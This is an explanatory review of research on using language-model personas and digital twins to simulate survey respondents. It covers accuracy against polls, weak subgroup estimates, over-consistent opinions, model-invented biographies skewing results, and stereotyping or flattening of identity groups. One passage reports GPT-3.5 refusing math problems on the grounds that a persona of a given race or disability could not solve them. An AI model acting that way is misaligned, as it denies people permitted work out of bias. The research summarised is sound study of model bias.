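The researchers started with a table of 21 million combinations of state and personal characteristics, adjusted to match the 2024 election results and Pew's 2026 figures for party identification. They drew 1,000 personas for each state from this table and used OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol to estimate how likely each persona was to vote for each candidate. They compared the forecasts with polling averages from the same day and, after the election, with preliminary returns.

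| | Personas | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin (root-mean-square) | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The root-mean-square error is the square root of the average squared error, so it gives extra weight to large misses. Here it measures error in the margin between the two candidates, which changes by two points when 1% of voters switch sides. An 8.3-point error in the margin is therefore only about 4 points in each candidate's share, which is the fairer number to compare with the errors for Trump approval.

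Much of the difference between the methods comes from their average lean. Removing that lean from the total error leaves the error that varies from race to race, which is √(8.3² − 5.7²), or about 6.0 points, for the personas and √(6.4² − 3.8²), or about 5.1, for the polls. With only 14 races, a gap of less than a point is weak evidence that polls capture differences between states better. But the personas had no advantage in this test, on a subject that Morris, Leff and Enns consider close to a best case for the method.

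The personas also depended on human data. The sample included the 2024 results and party identification figures before the model answered anything, and a forecaster could probably have predicted the winners of several of these races from that information alone. Adding a simple forecast of this kind to the comparison would show how much the language model contributed.

Verasight then compared the personas with a large human survey of voters, the CNN Voter Poll. The simulated differences between demographic groups were mostly in the right direction, correlating with the real ones at 0.79, but they were too small. The errors were largest among young voters, independents and people who had not voted in 2024. GPT-3 had the same weakness in the first silicon samples, where it predicted the votes of pure independents little better than chance. Six years later, personas still do worst with voters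 whose party loyalty doesn't decide their vote, who are often the people campaigns most want to understand.

### Groups within the country

A national estimate can be accurate even when the estimates for groups within it are not, as in Verasight's first test. The best national estimate of Trump approval was off by about 4 points. Errors for the main demographic groups averaged about 8 points according to the original report, though Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* gives the average as 10. The error on Trump disapproval was as large as 15 points for Black respondents, and it reached 30 for the smallest groups.

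Some of this error is sampling noise in the human survey. A group that makes up 1 percent of the population has about 15 members in a sample of 1,500, which gives a margin of error of roughly 25 points. A 30-point error for that group means very little. But a representative sample of that size would include about 180 Black adults, with a margin of error of around 7 points, so sampling noise alone is unlikely to explain a 15-point error for them.

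The model misclassified about 20 percent of the people who disapproved of Trump as approving of him. If 55 percent of the public disapproved, those errors alone would raise his predicted approval by 11 points. The overall estimate was within about 4 points of the actual figure only because the model made similar mistakes in the opposite direction.

Kennedy and colleagues found that accuracy fell substantially for less common combinations of traits, such as Black Republicans. This contradicts the suggestion, made by some people, that personas would be most useful for groups that pollsters struggle to reach. Models are trained on a great deal of text about how Black Americans vote and how Republicans vote, which are opposite patterns, but on much less about people who are both. Even so, Kennedy and colleagues consider the models' performance impressive compared with other sources of synthetic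 data, which are harder to use.

The broadest test of American groups, *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, December 2026), used ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada on health, employment, crime, politics, technology use, education and values. Three leading models answered for groups defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. Their answers were less accurate than assigning every group the survey's average answer.

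This can happen even when a model has some accurate information about the groups. Suppose 50 percent of the public supports a policy, with 45 percent support in one group and 55 percent in another. Using the public average as the estimate for each group gives an error of 5 points. The table shows two simulations with larger errors.

| | Group A | Group B | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real support | 45% | 55% | – |
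| National average for both | 50% | 50% | 5 points |
| Simulation with too large a gap | 40% | 62% | 6 points |
| Simulation with the right gap, but too high overall | 53% | 63% | 8 points |

This is a difficult test for the model because the average comes from the survey itself, while the model has to estimate both the overall level of support and the differences between groups. Researchers with a completely new question would not have that average, but those who have a national poll and want personas to estimate opinion within groups would, and Ratto's result is discouraging for that use. Chen and colleagues found a similar weakness when their simple lookup table predicted individuals' answers better than language models did.

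Ratto also found that, across all the questions, the models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no job, and for racial and ethnic minorities. The models rarely identified which groups differed most. Depending on the topic, they made differences between groups too small or too large, which may be one reason why Pew and Verasight found errors in opposite directions. When the questions were about access to services and other experiences of daily life, the models could erase real differences. An agency that used personas to find out who has trouble getting a service could therefore miss those people.

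### With and without the description

Taday Morocho and colleagues tested whether demographic descriptions help models reproduce opinion, using 31 questions from the American part of the World Values Survey. They asked each question once with a respondent's demographic description and once without it, keeping everything else the same. They used two small models that anyone can download, Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-4B.

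The table shows how often the answer exactly matched the real respondent's. Choosing at random would be right about 27 percent of the time.

| Respondents | Llama, no persona | Llama, persona | Qwen, no persona | Qwen, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 37.0% | 36.6% | 39.1% | 39.8% |
| Lower education | 32.9% | 36.2% | 33.7% | 36.1% |
| Higher education | 38.4% | 37.5% | 41.3% | 41.3% |
| Low income | 34.7% | 36.6% | 36.9% | 38.5% |
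| Black | 33.7% | 33.9% | 35.2% | 36.8% |
| White | 38.0% | 37.3% | 40.3% | 40.7% |

Adding eight facts about each person to the prompt lowered overall accuracy by 0.4 points for one model and raised it by 0.7 for the other, compared with using no persona. Neither change was statistically significant. Without a persona, the prompt for a given question is the same for every respondent, so the model can do little more than guess what Americans in general would say.

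Taday Morocho and colleagues emphasize that personas can shift errors onto particular groups, and accuracy did fall for some small groups. But for both models, persona descriptions slightly raised accuracy among people with less education or low incomes, and slightly narrowed the gap between Black and white respondents. The lower-education group had only 45 people, so these gains may not hold up in a larger sample. Accuracy for these groups also remained below that for better-off and white respondents.

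Using a persona barely changed the scores on most questions but changed a few considerably. On the question about confidence in the United Nations, both models gave more exact matches with a persona. But Llama's answers were no closer on the scale on average, probably because its remaining mistakes were larger.

Llama 2 dates from 2023 and both models are very small by current standards, so these results alone don't show how a leading model would perform. But Peng et al. and Park et al. used stronger models and also found only small gains from demographic facts. Because such facts leave much of a person's outlook unknown, several companies and researchers have turned to digital twins.

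### Opinions that fit together too well

People often mix liberal and conservative views, such as wanting both higher taxes on the rich and tighter limits on abortion. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, tested whether personas combine opinions in the same way. They had 28 models answer 52 attitude questions while playing demographic personas, and compared the correlations between the answers with those in the 2024 General Social Survey.

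Political scientists use the term "constraint" for how strongly one opinion predicts another. Barrie and Cerina measured it partly with principal component analysis, which finds the single scale that explains the most variation in the answers. In American politics this scale often runs roughly from left to right. The more closely people's views follow it, the larger the share of the variation it explains.

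If each of the 52 questions had the same correlation r with every other, the first component would explain (1 + 51r) / 52 of the variation. That share is about 12 percent when r is 0.1 and about 31 percent when r is 0.3. A population with the higher correlation would therefore look much more ideological by this measure, even if the totals for every question were the same in both populations. Barrie and Cerina's other measure is based on the determinant of the table of correlations, which is 1 when no answers are correlated and falls to 0 when some answers can be predicted perfectly from the rest.

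Across the models, personas showed substantially more constraint than people. Their answers depended too much on the main scale and missed weaker patterns that divide people in other ways. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that their simulated Lithuanian employees were similarly over-coherent, and warn that this can make researchers overconfident about the size of an effect.

Barrie and Cerina's data suggest that the personas' opinions are more consistent than people's because the models derive many opinions from the same few facts. When Barrie and Cerina accounted for demographic traits, the links between opinions weakened far more among the personas than among people. A description that suggests a conservative view on one question seems to suggest conservative views on all the others too. A campaign that used such a sample to look for voters with mixed views would probably find too few.

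## Does knowing more about each person improve the simulation?

Demographics leave out most of what makes two neighbours disagree, so the obvious way to improve a weak persona is to add detail. Researchers can ask a real person more questions and put the answers in the prompt, or they can have a language model invent a biography that fits the demographics. Only the first method adds new information about anyone, though the resulting prompts may look equally detailed.

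Real detail does improve predictions, though how much depends on whether it bears on the question. Invented detail has often made simulations worse.

### Two hours of conversation

The best-known case for fuller descriptions comes from Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, the first version of the interview study with 1,052 Americans. They reported that the digital twins reproduced participants' answers to the General Social Survey 85 percent as accurately as the participants reproduced their own. The twins, then running on GPT-4o, picked the participant's exact answer 68.85 percent of the time, so they were wrong on almost a third of the questions. The participants gave the same answer two weeks later 81.25 percent of the time, and 68.85 / 81.25 is about 0.85.

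On the same scale, personas with only age, gender, race and political ideology scored 71 percent. Personas built from a paragraph that each participant wrote about themselves scored 70, so the paragraph was no better than the four demographic facts. Personas built from the interview scored 14 to 15 points higher than either.

The 2026 version of the study reran the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5. In the last column below, 0 percent means a method does no better than always choosing the most common answer, and 100 percent means it matches people's answers as consistently as they do themselves.

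| Basis for the prediction | Exact matches | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Survey answers alone, with the question being predicted removed from the prompt, worked about as well as the interview. The interview helped more with questions on work, background, religion and well-being, and the survey helped more with questions on attitudes, so using both worked better than using either alone.

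When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80 percent of each interview transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent. Reducing the transcripts to bullet points lowered accuracy by less than a point, so the benefit came mostly from what people said rather than how they said it. The interviews directly answered about 10 percent of the survey questions and gave the model some basis for inferring the answers to another 40 percent. For example, a participant who mentions studying full-time probably has no supervisor at work.

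The fuller prompts also made the sample as a whole more realistic. The spread ratio rose from 0.70 with demographics to 0.87 with interviews and surveys combined, and the average correlation between answers to different questions fell from 0.36 to 0.21, closer to the participants' 0.12. In five psychology experiments, demographic personas typically exaggerated the effect of the treatment eightfold. Twins built from both interviews and surveys still exaggerated it almost fivefold, so a researcher who used them to choose a sample size would recruit far too few people.

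Neither demographics nor interviews helped predict participants' choices in five economic games, where they decided how much money to share with or entrust to someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.28 with interviews, no better than predicting the average choice for everyone. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews bring out how people understand themselves, which may be a poor guide to what they do when generosity costs them money.

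Three of the researchers later co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, and a fourth owns shares in it. They had designed the study and collected the data before the company existed.

### Five hundred answers, then new questions

Peng and colleagues gave digital twins a harder test. They started from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset in which about 2,000 Americans had each spent nearly two and a half hours answering more than 500 questions on their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and demographics. The researchers invited the same people back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 preregistered outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article or accept an algorithm that screens job applicants. The researchers gave each twin its person's earlier answers, about 128,000 characters, and then the new questions.

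The twins' average accuracy was 0.748, compared with 0.746 for personas with only the 14 demographic facts, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The twins reflected differences between people better. Their correlation with people, averaged over the outcomes, was 0.197, compared with 0.145 for demographic personas. But a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation between people.

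The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins' group averages were also poor, missing the human average by 0.35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues point out that asking ten people would give an average about as accurate.

The twins worked best for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. They were better at ranking people on questions about personality, reasoning and interactions with technology than on politics, or on questions where one answer sounds more respectable. On questions with a correct answer, the twins tended to get it right even when their human counterparts did not.

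Changing the settings made little difference to the results. The main results used GPT-4.1, and the highest correlation under any set-up was 0.232. Newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, did no better, although all of these models are now old. A summary a tenth as long as a person's full record worked about as well as the full record.

### Why 85 percent and 0.2 can both be right

An earlier test of the same dataset, Twin-2K-500, had seemed more favorable. The twins' accuracy was 72 percent, or 88 percent after dividing by people's own consistency. The later studies used the same accuracy formula and got 0.748, slightly above the original 72 percent. Their results looked worse because Peng and colleagues compared the twins with demographic personas, which the first test did not do, and examined whether the twins' answers distinguished one person from another.

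The two teams also calculate correlation differently. Park and colleagues correlate each person's answers with the twin's across many questions, which usually gives a higher figure. Peng and colleagues take one question at a time and correlate all the people's answers with their twins', which is the relevant measure for a company that wants to know who will buy its product.

Arithmetic explains only part of the disagreement, however. The studies also differ in how closely the information about each person relates to what is being predicted. Park and colleagues' interviews covered people's families, jobs, health and politics, which the General Social Survey also covers. Personality tests and logic puzzles have much less to do with whether someone would share an article. Park and colleagues found no gain either when they used economic games to test behaviour that their interviews did not cover.

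Peng and colleagues objected that nobody outside the interview team could check how much the interviews overlapped with the survey. The 2026 version answers part of this objection by screening every pairing of interview and survey questions for near-duplicates and removing 27 survey questions. It also repeats one of Peng and colleagues' tests. Demographic personas agreed with a persona that had no personal information 75 percent of the time, and with the real person only 61 percent. Twins with interviews and survey answers agreed with the persona that had no personal information 64 percent of the time, and with the real person 73 percent. On survey questions, at least, enough relevant detail can make a twin resemble its person more than the underlying model.

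### A typical answer for an untypical person

Even accurate detail helps only up to a point, because a model can treat a profile as a better guide to a person's opinions than it is. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built personas from 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. The profiles included personal values as well as demographics. They then estimated the typical answer for each profile on 15 attitude questions, and compared it with the answers given by the models and by the real people.

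| | Correlation with the typical answer | Correlation with the actual person |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Real people | 0.44 | – |

The models' answers were more typical of the profile than those of real people who fit it. Among real people, the profile explained 19.2 percent of the variation in answers, so no method using these profiles could reach a correlation with individuals much above 0.44 (the square root of 0.192). The models reached roughly 60 percent of that. They gave too much weight to a few facts in the profile, usually the ones closest in meaning to the question.

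Asking a model the same question repeatedly does not reproduce the variation among people that a profile leaves unexplained. The variation between runs was only 12 percent as large. When Suchecki and Florès withheld the three most influential facts, the models based their answers on a few of the remaining ones. The researchers warn that a longer profile may make a persona more predictable without making it more like the person.

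### Biographies that a model makes up

Interviews are expensive, and a language model can write a thousand life stories in an afternoon. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, tested what this does to a simulated population. They started with census combinations of age, sex, race and state, and had models add detail in three ways:

- a table of checkable facts, such as education, income and occupation
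- the same table with subjective traits added, such as political views, hobbies and quirks
- a free-form biography.

In one example, the census facts describe a 32-year-old Hispanic woman in Texas. The model makes her a financial analyst, then names her Elena Moreno and gives her a strong connection to her heritage, though no real person supplied these details.

Li and colleagues produced about a million personas with six open models and had them vote in past presidential elections. Personas with only census data came closest to the real results. Each addition of model-written detail moved the vote further left. In the 2024 simulation with Llama 3.1 70B, personas with full biographies gave every state to the Democrats. The 2016 and 2020 simulations showed the same drift, even though those results were probably in the training data. The drift also persisted when one model wrote the personas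 and another voted.

Having a model write the biographies undoes the central correction in silicon sampling, because it reintroduces the model's own skewed mix of people. If half of a group is liberal but 70 percent of the biographies describe liberals, the simulated vote will be skewed even if the model simulates each person perfectly.

The effect also appeared outside politics. As the biographies grew, more personas preferred a $35,000 low-emission car to a $25,000 higher-emission one, liberal arts degrees to science and engineering, and the musical *La La Land* to *Transformers*. Li and colleagues had no human answers to these questions, so they can show that the personas' answers changed but not which version was closer to the public.

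They found a likely cause in the tone of the longer descriptions, which were more cheerful, full of words such as "proud", "family" and "community", and rarely mentioned hardship. Simulated people without debt, illness or loneliness seem particularly unsuitable for a survey about health or welfare.

Some invented stories help. Moon and colleagues collected life stories from base models, matched them to real respondents, and found that they worked better than plain demographic lists. Ye and colleagues adapted the idea by having a model write a story for each respondent's profile, and got mixed results on a test of telling real headlines from false ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the stories raised the average error from 0.257 to 0.304 with GPT-5.2 and from 0.192 to 0.203 with Claude Haiku 4.5, but lowered it from 0.235 to 0.217 with DeepSeek-V3.2. The matching may explain the difference, since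 Moon and colleagues could choose from a large pool of stories, while Ye and colleagues used whatever the model wrote.

### Choosing facts that bear on the question

If relevance matters more than volume, it should help to give the model only the facts that matter for each question. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, tried this with the LISS panel, which has surveyed the same Dutch households for years. They built personas for 500 people from answers given before 2023 and tested them on the same people's later answers. In the fullest version, software searched each person's history for the earlier answers closest in meaning to the new questions and added them to the prompt. These are the results for GPT-5.4 on the panel's regular questionnaires:

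| Information in the prompt | Exact matches | Jensen–Shannon divergence from human answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 0.530 |
| 34 background facts | 50.7% | 0.375 |
| Plus a summary of earlier answers | 52.1% | 0.338 |
| Plus the most similar earlier answers | 53.1% | 0.306 |

Adding years of survey history to the background facts raised individual accuracy by 2.4 points. The distribution of answers improved more, with divergence falling by 42 percent from the first row to the last. But when Jia and colleagues separately clustered the people and the personas by their answers, the two sets of clusters had almost nothing in common. A marketing team that used such personas to segment its customers would probably get the segments wrong.

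The personas did best on family, religion, politics and values, and worst on personality, leisure and social life. They were also most accurate where researchers need them least, on questions that nearly everyone answers alike and for people with common patterns of answers.

*From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) similarly concludes from the Twin-2K-500 data that performance is limited more by which earlier answers the model uses, and how it uses them, than by how many it has. Which information is relevant also depends on the purpose. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) found that free-text personas improved some models' estimates of the differences between supporters of different parties and worsened others'. Better predictions of individuals do not guarantee a better estimate of the gap between two groups.

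Verasight had the same problem across four experiments. After its first test with demographic personas, it added people's voting records and their opinion of Trump's tariffs, and used step-by-step reasoning and a newer model. Predictions of the congressional vote improved, but those of Trump's approval got worse and those on immigration remained poor. A third experiment, on 52 questions mostly outside politics, had an average error of 14.5 points.

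For the fourth experiment, Verasight built the strongest system it could. It drew 1,000 people from census records and used its surveys of about 15,000 Americans to estimate each one's party, ideology, 2024 vote, news habits and view of the economy. Because these attitudes are statistical estimates that no real person's answers can confirm, the personas are not strictly digital twins. The error was 2.1 points on Trump's approval and 1.8 on the congressional vote, close to what a second human poll would give, but 11.0 on the federal budget and 12.8 on how much people had heard about the American strike on Venezuela. As in Verasight's first test, the system did best where party loyalty largely decides the answer.

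Adding information sometimes made the simulation worse. When Verasight put current news in the prompt, the personas' answers moved towards the estimate of national opinion it included, as if it were an instruction, and lost much of their variety. Increasing the number of personas from 500 to 5,000 lowered the average error by only 0.1 points.

Ye and colleagues' MetaPersona uses published social science to choose which facts to include in each persona. They used GPT-5.2 to extract variables and the links between them from the titles and abstracts of 11,638 studies. For a new topic, the system finds the 20 most relevant studies and selects three traits that connect demographics to the outcome. For belief in false news, these include a habit of careful reflection and knowledge of how the media work. The system then gives each persona a value for each trait, drawn at random from the range the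 evidence suggests for someone with those demographics.

MetaPersona had the lowest error on the main test with all three models. It also did much better at simulating software developers' feelings about AI tools. With GPT-5.2, its agreement with the real respondents was 0.320, compared with 0.073 for the best alternative, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Results were mixed on the question of whether governments should reduce income differences, and with GPT-5.2 MetaPersona led on no measure.

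The size of the gain for individual developers is surprising, because MetaPersona adds only traits that someone with the same demographics might have. These traits give the model no new information about the individual, but presumably they help it make better use of the demographics it already has. The evidence behind the traits is also thinner than one might expect from 11,638 studies, because most abstracts give only the direction of a link and GPT-5.2 estimated its strength.

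The most useful facts for building a persona are therefore a real person's answers to related questions. These answers help most with stable attitudes and circumstances, and least with spending decisions, unfamiliar situations and recent news. If collecting them is impossible, a plain census profile is safer than a long invented biography, unless published research shows which traits matter for the topic.

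The evidence for that advice comes almost entirely from people in rich Western countries. Park, Peng, Li and Verasight all simulated Americans, and the other large tests used Dutch and European respondents. Suchecki and Florès cite a rare exception, a study that matched personas to 67,201 people in 74 countries. Its models matched individuals only modestly and recovered most demographic patterns but only about half of the cultural ones. In Bangladesh, *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (2025) found that model-generated personas fell well short of human responses.

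Park and colleagues leave open whether interviews would help as much in other languages and cultures. They may help less, because much of the benefit came from the model's inferences, which depend on what it knows about the society. For example, if a woman in Kumasi mentions her church and her traders' association, those details will improve the prediction only if the model knows what belonging to them usually means there.

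## When do personas exaggerate group differences, and when do they erase them?

Critics say synthetic personas caricature groups, making the differences between them larger or more stereotyped than they are. They also say personas flatten groups, making different groups, or the people within one group, look more alike than they are. There is good evidence for both criticisms, sometimes from the same simulation. Personas tend to exaggerate differences that match a familiar stereotype, especially when the prompt includes little besides the person's group. They tend to erase differences that people rarely write about, or that get lost among many other details. In both cases, the people within each group usually vary too little.

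### A wide gap between two uniform groups

Suppose a country has equal numbers of rural and urban residents, who rate their agreement with a statement from 1 to 5. Each group has people who choose each of the five answers, but rural residents agree slightly more on average. The table compares their answers with those from three simulations.

| | Rural mean | Urban mean | Gap | Standard deviation within each group | Variation explained by group |
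|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.3 | 2.7 | 0.6 | 1.27 | 5% |
| Simulation A | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.45 | 83% |
| Simulation B | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 1.30 | 0% |
| Simulation C | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0% |

The national mean is 3.0 in every row. In simulation A, nearly all rural personas answer 4 and nearly all urban ones answer 2, which exaggerates the difference between the groups and reduces the variation within them. Simulation B gives both groups the national distribution, so its national result is perfect but the difference between the groups disappears. Simulation C loses both the difference between the groups and the variation within them.

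The last column is eta-squared (η²), the variance between groups divided by the total variance. For the real people it is 0.3² / (0.3² + 1.27²), or about 5 percent, and for simulation A it is 1² / (1² + 0.45²), or about 83 percent. Eta-squared can also rise when the gap between groups stays the same. With the real gap of 0.6 and simulation A's narrow spread within groups, it would be about 31 percent. A high eta-squared can therefore come from exaggerated differences between groups (caricature), reduced variation within them (flattening), or both.

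### Early tests for stereotypes

In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) looked for stereotypes in models' descriptions of imagined people. Speakers tend to treat some groups as the default and mention, or "mark", only the others. The researchers collected descriptions of people from marked and unmarked groups, then identified the words that were unusually common for each marked group. For example, if "strong" appeared in 40 of 100 descriptions of Black women and 3 of 100 descriptions of white men, it would count as a distinguishing word for Black women.

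GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used more stereotypes in their descriptions of people than human writers did when given the same prompts. But describing a person and answering a survey as that person are different tasks, and a model could be good at only one of them.

The second test, *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023), measures caricature in the answers themselves. *CoMPosT* defines caricature as exaggerating the features that set a persona apart, at the expense of a meaningful response to the topic. In one example, GPT-4 discusses computers and electronics when it answers as a "person", but focuses on identity when it answers as a "nonbinary person".

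The method has two steps. First, a classifier tries to tell the persona's answers from those of an unspecified "person" on the same topic. If it can't, there is no caricature. If it can, the second step measures whether the answers resemble talk about the persona more than talk about the topic:

exaggeration = [s(persona and topic) − s(topic only)] / [s(persona only) − s(topic only)]

Here s is the average similarity between a set of answers and a scale running from words typical of the topic to words typical of the persona. If s is 0.1 for answers with only a topic, 0.5 for answers with only a persona and 0.4 for answers with both, the exaggeration is (0.4 − 0.1) / (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.75. A score of 0 means the answers with both match the topic-only answers on this scale, and a score of 1 means they match the persona-only answers.

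Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 caricatured political groups and marginalised racial and ethnic groups most, and that it caricatured more on general, uncontroversial topics. Because their method doesn't need human answers, it is useful for groups nobody has surveyed, but its score can't show whether real members of the group would also have brought up their identity.

*Bias Runs Deep* (Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) tested how personas affect models' reasoning on questions whose answers should not depend on identity, such as math problems. With GPT-3.5, 80 percent of the personas showed bias, and the model sometimes declined a problem on the grounds that a person of that race or with that disability could not solve it. GPT-4 Turbo did better, but 42 percent of its personas still showed bias. When models simulate opinions, some differences between personas are intended, so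 researchers need human answers to tell a real difference from a stereotype.

### Groups as outsiders imagine them

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, collected such answers from 3,200 participants in the United States. The study covered 16 identities based on race, gender, race and gender combined, age or disability. For each identity, some participants answered as members of the group and others answered as they imagined a member would. Four models from 2023, including GPT-4, were told to speak from that identity's perspective and given the same questions. Each set contained 100 answers, mostly short paragraphs.

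Wang and colleagues expected the models to resemble the outsiders. People writing online rarely state which groups they belong to, so a phrase like "a blind person" often appears in something a sighted person wrote. A model that learns from such text would associate the phrase with outsiders' ideas about blind people.

To test this, they converted each answer into numbers representing its meaning and checked whether the model's answers were closer to the insiders' or the outsiders'. They used six measures of closeness for each of the four models, which gives 24 comparisons per question for each group. When the question was what it is like to be a member of the group, the models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' in 23 of 24 comparisons for white people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On two political questions, which together gave 48 comparisons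 per group, the figures were 32 for non-binary people, 27 each for Generation Z and people with impaired vision, 26 for women, and only 15 for white people.

In one answer about immigration, GPT-4 played a person with impaired vision and said that it could not fully see pictures of crowds at the border. A sighted person might imagine a blind person saying this, but it has little to do with immigration policy.

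The outsider effect did not appear for every group, and it disappeared when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive or to rephrase something positively. In many cases, the human insiders and outsiders did not differ significantly, so it matters little which of the two a model resembles in those cases.

The evidence of flattening was more consistent. For nearly every model, identity and measure, the personas' answers varied less than those of real members of the group. When Wang and colleagues placed the answers on five-point scales, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically covered only three points. The models' non-binary personas often complained that other people ignored their pronouns. Real non-binary participants, including one who uses both "he" and "they", described more varied experiences.

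A supplementary analysis found that all four models also exaggerated the differences between identities, more than the human outsiders did. As in simulation A, the personas differed too much between groups and too little within them.

Wang and colleagues tried three remedies:

- **Names instead of labels.** They replaced "a Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre, because online text is more often linked to an author's name than to a stated race. This often brought answers closer to those of Black participants, though not all the way, and there were exceptions, including Black men with Llama 2. It helped less with white men and women.
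- **More randomness.** They raised GPT-4's temperature, the setting that controls how often it picks less likely words, from 1.0 to 1.4. At 1.4 the text became nonsense. Even then, the answers matched human variety only in their unusual word combinations, not in meaning.
- **Descriptions without demographics.** Some researchers use personas only to collect a wide range of ideas. For that purpose, short invented biographies about pets and favourite meals produced the widest range on three of the four models. On the fourth, star signs and personality types worked well.

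The last remedy is useful for brainstorming, but it can't help a pollster who needs to know what a particular group thinks.

### When identity explains too much

The models in that study are several generations old, but Chen and colleagues found the same exaggeration in newer ones, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, using survey questions with fixed answers. They calculated eta-squared, the share of variation in answers explained by group membership, for people and for personas, and called the difference between the two a stereotyping index.

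Political views explained about 10 percent of the variation in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69 percent of the variation in the personas' attitudes. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5 percent for people and as much as 67 percent for personas. Across seven political groups, the share of real Americans with "a great deal" of confidence in banks ranged only from 13 to 24 percent, so a bank that relied on the personas would greatly overestimate a very small partisan divide.

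A high eta-squared can come from uniform answers within groups alone, but Chen and colleagues also measured the gaps between groups. For Sonnet, the typical gap between the highest and lowest groups was 2.3 times the human gap on the American questions and 2.5 times on the World Values Survey questions. In one case, views on whether the government or individuals should be responsible for people's welfare differed between education levels by under 5 points among people but by 74 points among personas.

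Asking the models for probabilities rather than a single choice did not remove the stereotyping. Sonnet's median index on the World Values Survey was 0.107 with single answers and 0.103 with probabilities. Using a larger model did not reliably help either, since Sonnet stereotyped more than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

Chen and colleagues then considered a team that uses personas to find which group has the strongest view on an issue. With Sonnet, the team would have picked the wrong group in 50 percent of the American comparisons and 72 percent of the international ones. In 28 percent of the international comparisons, Sonnet showed a gap of at least 25 points where people differed by 10 or less. For two other models, this share was as high as 41 percent.

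These last figures probably overstate the problem. The human gaps come from the full surveys, while the simulated ones come from about 100 respondents per question, and small groups differ by chance. If 100 respondents were divided evenly among seven groups and each had a 50 percent chance of agreeing, the highest and lowest groups would typically be about 35 points apart. Choosing the wrong group is also a minor error when the real groups are nearly equal. But chance can't explain the largest errors, such as the 74-point gap, whose 95 percent confidence interval runs from 60 to 86 points.

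### Exaggerated, invented and missing differences in taste

*Tastes without distinction* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how one simulation of musical taste can distort group differences in several ways. The study started with 9,249 respondents to a 2012 American survey on the arts and used GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 to generate 60 simulated copies of each, for 554,940 in all. Each copy was described by seven facts, such as age, race, income and education, and the model answered whether it liked each of 17 kinds of music.

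Real people liked about four of the 17 music genres on average, while the personas liked about seven or eight. For example, 19 percent of people liked folk music, compared with 82 percent of GPT-4.1's personas.

The table shows, in percentage points, how much more likely one group was than another to enjoy a genre, after accounting for the other facts in the persona. A negative number means the first group was less likely to enjoy it.

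| Genre | Groups compared | People | Personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reggae | White and other respondents | −3.9 | −40.4 |
| Bluegrass | White and other respondents | +12.2 | +49.9 |
| Electronic | White and other respondents | +1.6 | −13.6 |
| Pop | White and other respondents | +7.5 | −16.5 |
| Gospel | White and other respondents | −12.9 | −6.1 |
| Broadway | Women and men | +10.7 | +56.0 |
| Country | Women and men | +5.4 | +0.8 |

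The personas exaggerated the racial differences in taste for reggae and bluegrass, reversed the difference for pop, and halved it for gospel. They also showed a racial difference for electronic music, where the difference among human respondents was not statistically significant. They made Broadway musicals an overwhelmingly female taste but almost erased women's greater liking for country music, which fits the stereotype less well. They also associated classical music and jazz with high incomes, although income hardly predicted these tastes among the respondents.

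Averages can hide such errors because exaggerated and missing differences cancel out. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical strength of the link between liking one music genre and liking another was 0.247 for the personas and 0.264 for people. But the strongly linked pairs of genres differed. The link between country and bluegrass was 0.33 for people and 0.80 for the personas, while the link between blues and classic rock was 0.40 for people and 0.04 for the personas.

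Ma and colleagues suggest that models learn what people write about culture, such as that opera is for the elite and hip-hop is for the young. Much less text records what a typical retired teacher listens to. Their study can't test this explanation, but it fits the pattern of large differences where a stereotype exists and small ones elsewhere.

### A profession with one popular name

Personas can also erase differences because one answer is so common in the model's training text. *Synthetic Users vs. Human Respondents*, published in October 2026 by the user experience consultancy Nielsen Norman Group, tested a question about what to call the work of studying people's needs and improving products. The consultancy had 604 answers from technology and design professionals and obtained 120 more from Synthetic Users, a company that sells simulated research participants.

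UX-related terms were the most popular in both samples, used by 84 percent of the personas and about 70 percent of the people. The practical conclusion was therefore the same, but the personas used far fewer different terms.

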